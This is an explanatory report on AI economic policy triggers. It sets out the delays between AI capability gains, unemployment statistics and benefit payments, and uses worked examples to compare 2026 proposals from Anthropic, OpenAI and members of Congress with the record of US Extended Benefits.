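# Publication lags in the indicators proposed as triggers for AI policy

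## Triggers, indicators and the sources of delay

A policy trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts, enlarges or ends a policy when a regularly measured quantity (the indicator) crosses a set value (the threshold). The United States has used triggers for decades, most familiarly to lengthen unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. As AI systems have improved, companies, researchers and legislators have proposed triggers for AI policy. Some would use the unemployment rate, others a score on a capability test, a count of AI incidents or the computing power used to train a model. Each of these numbers reaches the government some time after the events it describes, and AI capability can change a great deal in the meantime.

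### Why fix a rule in advance

The usual argument for a trigger is that legislation is slow. Economists divide the wait for a government response to a recession into three parts, which the OpenStax textbook chapter *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* calls the recognition lag (finding out that a recession has begun), the legislative lag (passing a bill) and the implementation lag (getting the money out and the programs started). The legislative lag alone can outlast the recession. In 1960, presidential candidate John F. Kennedy received a proposal for a tax cut to end that year's recession. He recommended it to Congress in 1962, and Congress passed it in 1964, three years after the recession had ended, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

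When legislators agree on a rule beforehand, action doesn't have to wait for a vote. *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, by the economist Claudia Sahm, proposes the best-known short example. The government would send every adult a lump sum once the three-month average of the national unemployment rate was at least 0.50 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. The payments would total 0.7 percent of GDP in the first year. Sahm tested the rule on the figures available to policymakers at the time and found that it would have triggered payments within three months, on average, of the start of the past six recessions.

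In 2008, though, Congress enacted one-off rebates on February 13, and Sahm's trigger would not have fired until April. The rule would still have had two advantages. Officials could have built the payment system before the recession, and further payments would have followed automatically if unemployment kept climbing. Automatic further payments matter because an early trigger fires before anyone knows how bad the recession will get. The early rise in unemployment was about the same in 2001 as in 2008, but the total rise was more than twice as large in the later recession. Sahm also allowed for a weaker version, in which crossing the threshold prompts Congress to vote on a plan that is already written.

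Economists group such rules with automatic stabilizers like the income tax, which takes less from people as soon as they earn less. Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, another textbook chapter, describes these stabilizers as fiscal policy "without any inside lag", meaning no gap between the shock and the government's response. A trigger does have an inside lag, because it can't take effect until a statistic is published, whereas the income tax responds directly to each person's earnings.

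In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic (2026) applied the idea to AI in an economic policy framework that uses the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger". The framework proposes preparatory measures at about 5 percent unemployment, and expanded income support and retraining at about 10 percent. Bills that tie AI taxes or benefits to unemployment follow the same pattern. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. It concedes that official statistics date from slower-moving economies and do not yet track AI's effects fast enough.

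### From a new model to a benefit payment

Suppose the government has adopted Sahm's trigger, and in mid-January a laboratory finishes training a model that can do most of the routine work of insurance claims clerks.

The *transmission lag* is the time between a change in AI capability and a change in what an indicator measures. When a laboratory finishes training a model, only its own staff use it at first. After its release, insurers test it, connect it to their records and reorganise work around it. Much of the effect during this lag may not show up in unemployment figures. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where mobile robots take over internal transport while people still pick, pack and handle exceptions. Everyone keeps their job, and the first signs are in hours, pay and the pace of work. Insurers might likewise give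 the model half of each clerk's tasks and stop replacing clerks who leave. Suppose layoffs large enough to move the national unemployment rate come a year after training ended. The year is an assumption, but publishing the statistics faster would not shorten this lag, whatever its true length.

The next step depends on the *reference period*, the week, month or quarter that a published figure describes. For the US unemployment rate, it is one week a month. Interviewers contact 60,000 eligible households and ask what each member was doing in the survey week, which is usually the week that includes the 12th, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A clerk who loses a job the week after still counts as employed that month and first counts as unemployed a month later. In the example, the layoffs come just before January's survey week, so this step adds no delay. If they had come just after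 it, the wait would be about four weeks longer.

The next delay is the *publication lag*, the time from the end of the reference period to the first published figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics releases its payroll count in the same monthly report as the unemployment rate, on the third Friday after the week containing the 12th. For November 2026, the survey week ended on November 14 and the report came out on December 4, a lag of 20 days. The unemployment rate published at the start of a month describes the middle of the month before, though people often think it is only a few days old because of when it appears.

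The first published figure may later be corrected, which is called a *revision*. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) recorded that revisions in the same December 4 report took 78,000 jobs off the payroll counts for September and October. Whoever writes a trigger has to choose between acting on the first figure, which may be wrong, and waiting for a better one. Sahm preferred unemployment to economic output partly because output figures come later, are often revised, and would need two or three weak quarters to signal a recession. The trigger in the example does not wait for a revision.

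A rule can also add delay by requiring the indicator to stay past the threshold for a set time, called the *confirmation window*, before the trigger fires. The window is meant to prevent false alarms, in which the trigger fires although the condition it is meant to detect is absent. Sahm's rule has no separate window, but its three-month average has a similar effect. If the layoffs push unemployment up by 0.6 points and it stays there, the average rises by 0.2 points in January, 0.4 in February and 0.6 in March. Only the March figure reaches the threshold of 0.50, so averaging delays the trigger by two months. With a jump of 1.5 points, the average would have reached the threshold in January. Averaging therefore delays the response most when the shock is modest, which is also when a single month's reading is least reliable.

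The trigger fires in early April, when the March figure appears. The remaining delay is the *delivery lag*, the time between the trigger firing and the policy taking effect. In 2008 the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, estimated that it needed 60 days to program its systems once the details of the law were settled, and it could not send payments during the peak of the tax season. People received their money between May and July, roughly two and a half to five and a half months after the law passed. Unemployment insurance is prone to similar delays. Anthropic notes that in many states the old computer systems took months to implement emergency extensions during the pandemic. With a 60-day delivery lag, the clerks in the example receive their payments in early June.

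The *total delay* is the sum of the transmission lag, the publication lag, the confirmation window and the delivery lag, plus any wait for a revision. Here it is between 16 and 17 months. Less than five months of it comes after the layoffs. The publication lag, which is what people usually mean when they complain about late data, is less than one month.

### How much AI changes during the wait

A quantity that doubles every T months doubles L/T times during a delay of L months, so it grows by a factor of

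2^(L/T).

People most often use the time horizon as the measure of AI capability in this formula. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the independent evaluator METR, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.26 during a delay of 1.2 months (a third of a doubling time), about 3.2 during six months and about 10 during twelve months.

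Delays add up, but the growth factors that go with them multiply. For the claims clerks the calculation runs as follows.

| Part of the delay | Length in the example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission lag | 12 months (assumed) | 10 times |
| Publication lag | 20 days | 1.14 times |
| Confirmation window (averaging) | 2 months | 1.47 times |
| Delivery lag | 60 days | 1.47 times |
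| Total delay | between 16 and 17 months | about 25 times |

By the time the money arrives, the best models would have a time horizon about 25 times as long as that of the model that put the clerks out of work. Even if the government published its figures instantly, the ratio would be more than 20.

These factors are sensitive to T because T is in the exponent. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error of 10 percent either way would turn the tenfold growth over twelve months into anything from 8 to 13 times, which is tolerable for a rough calculation. The horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between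 people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A larger caveat is that equal tenfold increases in horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The choice of measure also matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at an 80 percent success rate, were 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam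 is right, the formula still holds, but T for messy real work is longer than 3.6 months and every factor in the table is smaller.

The formula describes measures of capability that grow exponentially, so it does not apply to the unemployment rate, which is a share of the labor force that cannot exceed 100 percent and can fall as well as rise. Tenfold growth from the 4.0 percent of November 2026 would put the rate at 40 percent within a year. According to Boushey, Nunn and colleagues (2019), it rose by 2 to 5 percentage points in the four US recessions before 2019. A 25-fold longer time horizon indicates how far the technology may have moved beyond the one the policy was responding to, but it does not imply 25 times as many layoffs.

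### Late, noisy and misdirected indicators

An indicator can be accurate but published too late to use. Others are published promptly but are still unsuitable for a trigger, either because they are noisy and may be far from the true value, or because they precisely measure the wrong thing.

The time horizon is an example of a noisy indicator. METR can measure it soon after a model comes out, but the estimate can be imprecise. In January 2026, a staff note from METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The writer could not tell whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. The upper bound is eleven times the lower, which is slightly more than a year's growth at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a trigger's threshold falls within that range, this uncertainty is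 as serious as a year's delay.

The US jobs report for November 2026 illustrates the other problem. Its data were only 20 days old when it appeared, and it put unemployment at 4.0 percent, down a tenth of a point, even though employers had cut 6,000 jobs that month. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that the rate fell because the workforce shrank by about 178,000, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Rainey quotes one economist who called the report "awesomely strong" and another who called it "shockingly weak". The figures do not tie those departures to AI, but a trigger based on the unemployment rate would have registered an improvement whatever their cause.

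Sahm had answered this objection by saying that changes in the unemployment rate are a remarkably reliable signal, at least at the start of recessions. That has been true of ordinary recessions, but it is weaker support for an AI trigger, because AI may cut hours and pay, or discourage people from looking for work, without a wave of layoffs. Under Anthropic's framework, governments would therefore watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income as well as the headline unemployment rate.

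The remedies also differ. Averaging over more months reduces noise but adds delay, and waiting longer does not help if the indicator measures the wrong thing.

### Liu's three governance lags

Liu's paper on embodied AI (robots and other machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world) divides the delay differently. Liu argues that the gap between deployment and public response is a bigger danger than job loss itself, because it determines whether governments can catch job loss and other harms before they become entrenched. The paper distinguishes three lags. The *observational lag* is the time until deployment and its effects on tasks become reliably visible. The *institutional lag* runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, which means a new legal obligation, a formal review or a funded program rather than a statement or preliminary consultation. The *distributive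 lag* runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support.

The scheme has a precursor in monetary economics. Milton Friedman, as quoted in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), distinguished the lag between the need for action and its recognition, the lag between recognition and action, and the lag between action and its effects.

Liu's observational lag covers the publication lag, any wait for a revision and the later part of the transmission lag, when firms are already using the technology but its effects are not yet visible. A trigger is meant to shorten the institutional lag by replacing a legislative debate with a confirmation window. The distributive lag ends when the delivery lag ends but starts much earlier, with the first measurable effect on workers. Because it overlaps with the other two, the three lags do not add up to a total, and the finer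 division is more useful for calculating one.

Liu's version does account for coverage, which a sum of months leaves out. A government may respond within weeks to every deployment it hears about and still be far behind if companies report only a few of them. Liu therefore proposes that large deployers and platform operators file standardized reports, and that triggers rely in the meantime on cruder signals, such as capital spending on autonomous systems and notices of workforce reductions. But Liu measures delay from deployment, so all three lags exclude the months in which a model exists only inside a laboratory, before any customer could report using it.

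## The unemployment rate as a trigger for AI taxes and benefits

A trigger that uses the unemployment rate needs no new reports from AI companies, because the US government already publishes the figure every month. In 2026, companies and members of Congress proposed at least five triggers for AI taxes and benefits. Four use the unemployment rate, and the fifth does not specify an indicator. The thresholds range from 5 percent to a level above any historical peak, and some of the rules would take effect only months after unemployment crossed the threshold.

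### Proposals from AI companies

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 has three tiers based on the unemployment rate. Tier 1 describes an economy with about 5 percent unemployment, where the headline figures look normal but jobs may be changing faster than workers can adapt. The government would prepare by expanding investment accounts that give people a stake in AI-driven growth, paying for training, and offering wage insurance, which tops up the income of people who lose a job and take a lower-paying one. In tier 2, at about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance, give extra help to workers in the hardest-hit industries, and make monthly payments to people whose benefits had run out. At that point Anthropic would also support rules to slow the displacement of workers, as long as they applied to every firm. Tier 3 begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Anthropic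 lists candidate policies for this tier, such as a basic income, taxes on AI use, and a sovereign wealth fund, but does not yet advocate any of them.

The framework would need more detail before it could work as a trigger. It does not specify whether one month at 10 percent is enough, and it gives no numerical threshold for tier 3. The highest monthly rate since the current series began in 1948 was 14.8 percent, in April 2020, while estimates for the worst year of the Great Depression are around 25 percent. Unemployment of 15 percent would trigger tier 3 if the threshold were the 2020 peak, but would fall about 10 points short if it were the Depression peak.

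Anthropic prefers the unemployment rate partly because it directly captures the health of the labor market. A companion post, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that if growth and unemployment both accelerate, high unemployment is the strongest single signal that much of society is not sharing in the gains. That combination would also help distinguish AI's effects from an ordinary recession, in which output falls while unemployment rises, but the tiers depend on unemployment alone and would treat the two cases alike. The rate also cannot show whether a rise is temporary or permanent, which matters because Anthropic thinks some measures that suit a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by strengthening the link between income and employment.

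Anthropic wants the investment accounts to start before any disruption is visible, without waiting for the unemployment rate to rise, because savings take years to grow. It designed its recommendations for the AI systems of June 2026 and those it expected within roughly a year. If unemployment takes longer than that to reach 10 percent, the tier 2 measures will take effect when AI is more capable than the systems Anthropic planned for.

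OpenAI had published a looser version of the idea in April. One item in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* is a set of automatic supports (cash, training and wage insurance) that would expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". The item names neither an indicator nor a number. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the list as "early and exploratory", and the company had received more than 400 responses to it by June. Because the trigger is "AI-driven" disruption, someone would have to work out how much of the disruption AI had caused. Anthropic's tiers avoid this difficulty by using the unemployment rate, which includes people who lost their jobs for any reason.

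### Bills in Congress

Early in 2026, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, was planning two bills on AI and work, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*. One would tax AI companies' revenues to pay for retraining, whatever the unemployment rate. The other would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters. Grant and loan programs, regulators and policymakers would then have to prioritize the effects of their decisions on employment. The outline of the second bill does not specify whether the rate must exceed 5.5 percent in every month or only on average over each quarter.

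The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses a sliding scale instead. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill on August 6, and the House referred it to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means. Large AI companies would pay either 2 percent of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliated companies, whichever is higher, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. These rates apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise as unemployment increases.

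The money would fund a new Work Protection Administration, which would make grants to create jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, explains that the tax rate would rise with unemployment so that the program could grow with the need for jobs.

According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, the bill ties the tax to U-4, which is slightly broader than the headline unemployment rate. U-4 also includes "discouraged workers", people who want a job and have looked for one in the past year but stopped because they believe there is no work for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes U-4 in the same monthly report as the headline rate, so using it adds no delay. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point higher, so the tax would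 begin to rise a little before the headline rate reached 5 percent.

A sliding scale works better than a single threshold when the data are noisy. If the published rate is 0.1 points too high, a sliding scale makes the tax slightly too high, whereas a single threshold could switch on a whole program. A sliding scale therefore has less need for a confirmation window, but it still has delays later in the process. PRIA describes an annual tax, with covered transactions taking effect a year after enactment. The receipts then go into a trust fund, and applicants compete for grants before anyone starts work.

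The tax would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI. Raising unemployment benefits in such a recession is not much of a problem, since people who have lost their jobs need money whatever the cause. Charging AI companies more because of a banking crisis, for example, is harder to justify. The bill's supporters could reply that the money pays for jobs, and more people need them in any recession. PRIA notes that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but that would bring back the discretion that an automatic rule is supposed to remove.

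Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls it draft legislation, and the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) leaves the bill number blank. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. Blake also says the bill may struggle to get out of the Republican-controlled committee without support from both parties.

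The 52 weeks may not include regular benefits. Wyden's previous bill on the subject also had a step at 8.5 percent, but it added the 52 weeks to at least 26 weeks of regular benefits, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Sen. Bennet's office. If the October draft works the same way, some people could receive benefits for 78 weeks. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), by contrast, describes the change as doubling benefits to 52 weeks.

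The trigger in the 2025 bill is the most exact of any discussed here. A state would offer 13 extra weeks of benefits if it met any one of three conditions:

- The three-month average unemployment rate, for the state or the country, is at least 5.5 percent.
- The national three-month average is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the preceding 12 months.
- At least 5 percent of the labor force is receiving unemployment benefits.

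The extra weeks would increase to 26 at 6.5 percent unemployment, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. The requirement of a 0.5-point rise is essentially the Sahm rule. States already extend benefits under older, weaker triggers, which Anthropic criticizes for firing late and unevenly.

The October draft also includes Transition Wages, a program that would support workers displaced by AI while they retrain. Eligibility would depend on how a person lost their job, so the program would not have to wait for a national statistic. The draft's new minimum standards for regular benefits would apply from January 1, 2028, unless a state adopted them sooner.

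None of these proposals is law. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### How the household survey produces the rate

The interviewers for the monthly household survey do not ask people whether they are unemployed. They ask about work and job search, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies each person from the answers. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work during the survey week counts as employed. Someone without a job counts as unemployed if they were available for work and had actively looked for it in the past four weeks, or if they were on temporary layoff and expected to be called back. The labor force consists of these two groups, and the unemployment rate is

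unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed).

Because the survey covers only a sample of households, its estimates contain sampling error. A change of less than about 0.2 percentage points from one month to the next is within the Bureau's 90 percent margin of error, so a reported rise from 5.4 to 5.5 percent may reflect only sampling error. Averaging over three months reduces this error less than averaging three independent samples would, because about three-quarters of the sample is the same from one month to the next. Each household stays in the survey for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four.

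The unemployment rate for a given month changes little after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculates its seasonal adjustments once a year, and in January 2026 this lowered the rate for November 2025 from 4.6 to 4.5 percent. A rule based on unemployment can therefore usually use the first published figure.

The rule can be applied only if there is an unemployment rate to use. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Bureau suspended most of its work. It published September's unemployment rate on November 20, about seven weeks late. There is no unemployment rate for October, because the Bureau did not conduct that month's survey and decided it could not collect the answers afterwards. People would have had to remember what they were doing in one particular week. The Bureau could still recover October's payroll count, because employers keep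 payroll records. November's unemployment rate came out on December 16, 11 days late.

As a result, no new unemployment rate came out between September 5 and November 20, a gap of 76 days, and there will never be an official rate for October 2025. Three of the three-month averages that Sahm's rule needs are missing a month. A rule that requires the rate to exceed 5.5 percent in every month of two quarters could not have taken effect at the end of 2025, however high unemployment was, unless it included a fallback for missing data.

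The latest published unemployment rate is 4.0 percent, for November 2026. That is 1.5 points below Schatz's threshold, 4.5 points below the top step in Wyden's bills and 6 points below the threshold for Anthropic's tier 2.

### The two-quarter rule on an invented path

Suppose unemployment is 4.5 percent in January and rises by 0.2 percentage points every month, and suppose Schatz's rule uses the average for each calendar quarter.

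| Quarter | Monthly rates (percent) | Average (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.5, 4.7, 4.9 | 4.7 |
| April to June | 5.1, 5.3, 5.5 | 5.3 |
| July to September | 5.7, 5.9, 6.1 | 5.9 |
| October to December | 6.3, 6.5, 6.7 | 6.5 |

The monthly rate first exceeds 5.5 percent in July. The third and fourth quarters are both above the threshold, but nobody can confirm the fourth until December's figure is published in early January. By then, the latest published rate is 6.7 percent and the actual rate is about 6.9 percent. The result would be the same if the rule required the rate to exceed 5.5 percent in every month, because it does so from July through December.

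The trigger fires almost six months after the July survey week. July's figure comes out in early August, so the publication lag accounts for only about three weeks of the delay. The confirmation window accounts for the other five months, during which AI time horizons grow by a factor of about 2.6 if they double every 3.6 months.

Sampling error is a poor reason for such a long window. By August the rate has exceeded the threshold for two months in a row and is 5.9 percent, 0.4 points above it. A rule that required only two consecutive months would fire in early September, four months sooner. The longer wait mainly keeps the rule from firing on a real but brief rise in unemployment, such as one that follows a hurricane. Whether that justifies a four-month delay depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Schatz's response, an instruction to agencies to consider employment, is easy to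 reverse, so it needs less protection than a large spending program would.

Using calendar quarters also makes the delay depend on when the rise begins. If the whole path started one month later, unemployment would first exceed 5.5 percent in August, but the average for July to September would still be 5.7 percent. The trigger would again fire in early January, less than five months after the crossing. If the path started two months later, the average for the same quarter would be exactly 5.5 percent, which would not exceed the threshold. The trigger would then not fire until early April, more than six and a half months after the crossing in September. With a moving average updated every month, the delay would not depend on when in the quarter the rise began.

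Unemployment in the Great Recession followed a path much like the invented one. It passed 5.5 percent in the summer of 2008 and averaged 6.0 percent in the third quarter and 6.9 percent in the fourth. Schatz's rule would have fired in January 2009, 13 months after the recession began. Unemployment rose much faster in the pandemic, from 4.4 percent in March 2020 to 14.8 percent in April, and averaged 13.0 percent in the second quarter and 8.8 percent in the third. The rule would have fired in October 2020, when the rate had already fallen below 8 percent. The rule imposes the same two-quarter wait whether unemployment has risen by a few tenths of a point or by 10 points, although a 10-point jump hardly needs confirmation.

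The other thresholds can also be applied to the invented path, assuming that unemployment was steady at 4.5 percent before January, that U-4 is 0.2 points above the headline rate, and that the rise continues at the same pace.

| Rule | Figure that meets it | Publication of that figure | Headline rate in that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-4 above 5 percent (H.R. 10044's tax starts to rise) | March, year 1 | Early April, year 1 | 4.9 percent |
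| Three-month average up 0.5 points (Sahm; Wyden's 2025 bill) | May, year 1 | Early June, year 1 | 5.3 percent |
| Above 5.5 percent for two quarters (Schatz) | December, year 1 | Early January, year 2 | 6.7 percent |
| Three-month average of 8.5 percent (top step of Wyden's 2025 bill) | October, year 2 | Early November, year 2 | 8.7 percent |
| 10 percent in one month (Anthropic's tier 2) | May, year 3 | Early June, year 3 | 10.1 percent |

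All five rules use the same monthly report, but the earliest triggers more than two years before the latest, mostly because their thresholds differ. A high threshold makes sense for a response that only a severe crisis would justify, such as a year of benefits, which the government can pay in arrears if they start late. It makes less sense for Anthropic's proposal to slow the displacement of workers, because much of that displacement would already have happened by the time unemployment reached 10 percent.

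Sahm's rule triggers seven months before Schatz's because it measures how far unemployment has risen from a recent low instead of its level. If unemployment started rising from 4.0 percent, Sahm's rule would trigger just as quickly, but every rule with a fixed threshold would take longer. A sensitive rule also produces more false alarms. In August 2024, the newly published rate for July raised the three-month average to just over 0.5 points above its earlier low, and no recession followed.

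### Effects that the unemployment rate misses

These calculations all assume that AI raises unemployment. If AI changes work in other ways first, the definitions in the household survey determine which of those changes affect the unemployment rate.

A fall in hiring raises the unemployment rate if the people who fail to find work keep looking, because someone who has never had a job counts as unemployed while searching for one. But the effect on the national rate can be small. Suppose recent graduates and other new entrants make up 5 percent of the labor force, and their unemployment rate rises by 10 points because companies have stopped recruiting junior staff. That would be as bad for them as a severe recession, but the national rate would rise by only half a point, from 4.0 to 4.5 percent, which is not close to any of the fixed thresholds in the table.

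The unemployment rate falls when unemployed people stop looking for work. In a labor force of 170 million, about the size of the American one, 4.0 percent unemployment means 6.8 million people. If 1 million of them stop looking, 5.8 million remain unemployed in a labor force of 169 million, and the rate drops to 3.4 percent. The same effect lowered the rate slightly in November 2026. H.R. 10044 handles this case better than the other proposals because it uses U-4, which also counts discouraged workers. If all 1 million met that definition, U-4 would not fall. However, U-4 would not count people who stopped looking because they went back to college or retired early.

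Cuts in hours or pay do not affect either measure. A translator whose work shrinks from 40 hours a week to 10 still counts as employed, and so does one who works the same hours for half the fee.

Benefit claims are no better a trigger than the unemployment rate. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen with known increases in unemployment. It also cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75 percent of unemployed people who were potentially eligible had not applied. The condition in Wyden's 2025 bill that depends on the number of people receiving benefits could therefore stay unmet while unemployment rose. Extending benefits would also not help people who never claimed them.

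To address these gaps, Anthropic says governments should watch other signals alongside unemployment. Data on labor force participation and underemployment come from the same household survey as the unemployment rate and are published on the same day, so including them would not lengthen the publication lag. Labor's share of income, however, is published quarterly, with a longer delay and larger revisions.

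However, the framework sets thresholds only for unemployment. If participation fell sharply while unemployment stayed at 4 percent, officials would have a reason to act but no rule requiring it, so the response would again depend on a political decision. Setting thresholds for the other signals would not be simple, because those signals also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Participation falls as the population ages, for example, so it might eventually cross a fixed threshold even if AI had no effect.

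Anthropic's framework begins with evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. It proposes monthly payments for new entrants who cannot find a job after a documented search, which would help this group, but it places these payments in tier 2, at about 10 percent unemployment. In the example of the new entrants, the national rate was 4.5 percent, so under a strict reading of the tiers those entrants would receive nothing.

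Wyden's 2025 bill has a more direct solution, a jobseeker allowance of $250 a week, usually for 26 weeks, for people outside regular unemployment insurance, including new entrants to the labor force. The payments would start without a trigger, though high unemployment could extend them. The October draft keeps a jobseeker allowance, which, like the income tax, would not have to wait for a national average to change. It would not cover people who keep their jobs at lower pay or people who have stopped looking for work.

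H.R. 10044 would also authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay, shorter hours and the growth of temporary jobs, according to PRIA. The tax rate would still depend on U-4, so a steep fall in hours or pay reported by the Bureau would not by itself change it.

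## Extended unemployment benefits: an existing automatic trigger and its record

The triggers proposed for AI policy in 2026 are untested, but the United States has had an automatic trigger based on unemployment since 1970. When unemployment in a state is high enough, the Extended Benefits program pays up to 13 or 20 more weeks of benefits after the 26 weeks that most states offer. Although an automatic extension should spare Congress from having to pass a new one in every recession, Congress has passed seven since the program began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits* (2022), and most states do not reach the program's threshold in most recessions.

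### How the benefits start and stop

The program uses two measures of unemployment. The *insured unemployment rate* is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of workers covered by unemployment insurance. States count the claims every week, and the program averages the rate over 13 weeks. The *total unemployment rate* is the state's ordinary unemployment rate, averaged over three months. The insured rate is usually lower, because many unemployed people do not qualify for benefits or never claim them.

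The Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), a final rule on how the program works, describes these tests:

| Measure | Threshold | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks | In state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | 5 percent | At least 120 percent of the average for the same 13 weeks in the previous two years | 13 | Required |
| Insured rate | 6 percent | None | 13 | Optional |
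| Total rate | 6.5 percent | At least 110 percent of the rate for the same three months in either of the previous two years | 13 | Optional |
| Total rate | 8 percent | Same as for 6.5 percent | 20 | Comes with the 6.5 percent test |

The comparison with earlier years, known as the *look-back*, limits the benefits to states where unemployment is rising as well as high.

Benefits start on the first day of the third week after the week in which a state meets a test, according to FindLaw's *Extended Benefit Periods* (2025), which reproduces the regulation. This adds a delay of about two weeks, and benefits cannot start before the government has published the data. They stop three weeks after the state first fails every test it uses. Once benefits start or stop, they must stay on or off for at least 13 weeks. This prevents them from switching on and off every few weeks, but a state can't restart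 them for three months, even if unemployment jumps the week after they end.

Like Sahm's three-month average, the 13-week average delays the response longest after a modest shock. If a state's insured unemployment rate jumps from 2 to 6 percent and stays there, the average takes ten weeks to reach 5 percent, compared with three weeks if the rate jumps to 15 percent.

Rounding can determine whether a state near a threshold meets it. Until April 2011, the Department of Labor truncated the look-back ratio for the total unemployment rate to two decimal places. A state with 8.0 percent unemployment, up from 7.3 percent, had a ratio of 1.096, which counted as 109 percent and fell short of the required 110 percent. The Department now rounds the ratio, so the same state would reach 110 percent and offer 20 extra weeks of benefits.

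### Late starts and emergency extensions

The program originally also had a national trigger, which extended benefits in every state when the national insured unemployment rate was at least 4.5 percent for three consecutive months. This trigger was on during the 1980 recession, the only recession between 1958 and 2020 for which Congress created no temporary program. Congress abolished the national trigger in 1981. In the recession of the early 1990s, the insured rate did not trigger extended benefits in many states, so in 1992 Congress let states add the tests based on total unemployment.

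States normally pay half the cost of extended benefits, which gives them a reason to avoid the more sensitive total-rate tests. Only 12 states had adopted these tests before February 2009, when a stimulus law shifted almost the whole cost to the federal government. *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (Congdon and Vroman, 2021) reports that another 26 states and the District of Columbia then adopted them. Extended benefits started in 42 of the 53 state and territorial programs between 2008 and 2012. More than two-thirds of the people who received a first payment in those years did so because their state had adopted the tests after the 2009 law.

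*Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Department of Labor announced extended benefits in California on March 28, 2009, more than 15 months after the recession began. The state's total unemployment rate was already 9.7 percent, more than three percentage points above the lower threshold. Slow statistics can't explain most of that delay. Congress had started a separate emergency program in July 2008, so legislation was faster than the automatic trigger in this case.

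During the pandemic, the trigger fired much sooner. The Department announced extended benefits for Minnesota on May 3, 2020, and for California a week later, within two months of the first mass layoffs. By late August, 51 of the 53 programs were paying extended benefits. The shock was so large that the 13-week average hardly delayed the response. Even so, Congress had already passed its own extension in March.

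Starting extended benefits late does less harm than starting most programs late, because someone who loses a job at the beginning of a recession can usually draw regular benefits for 26 weeks. An extension that starts five months into the recession still reaches them in time, but one that starts after 15 months is too late unless Congress provides benefits in the meantime.

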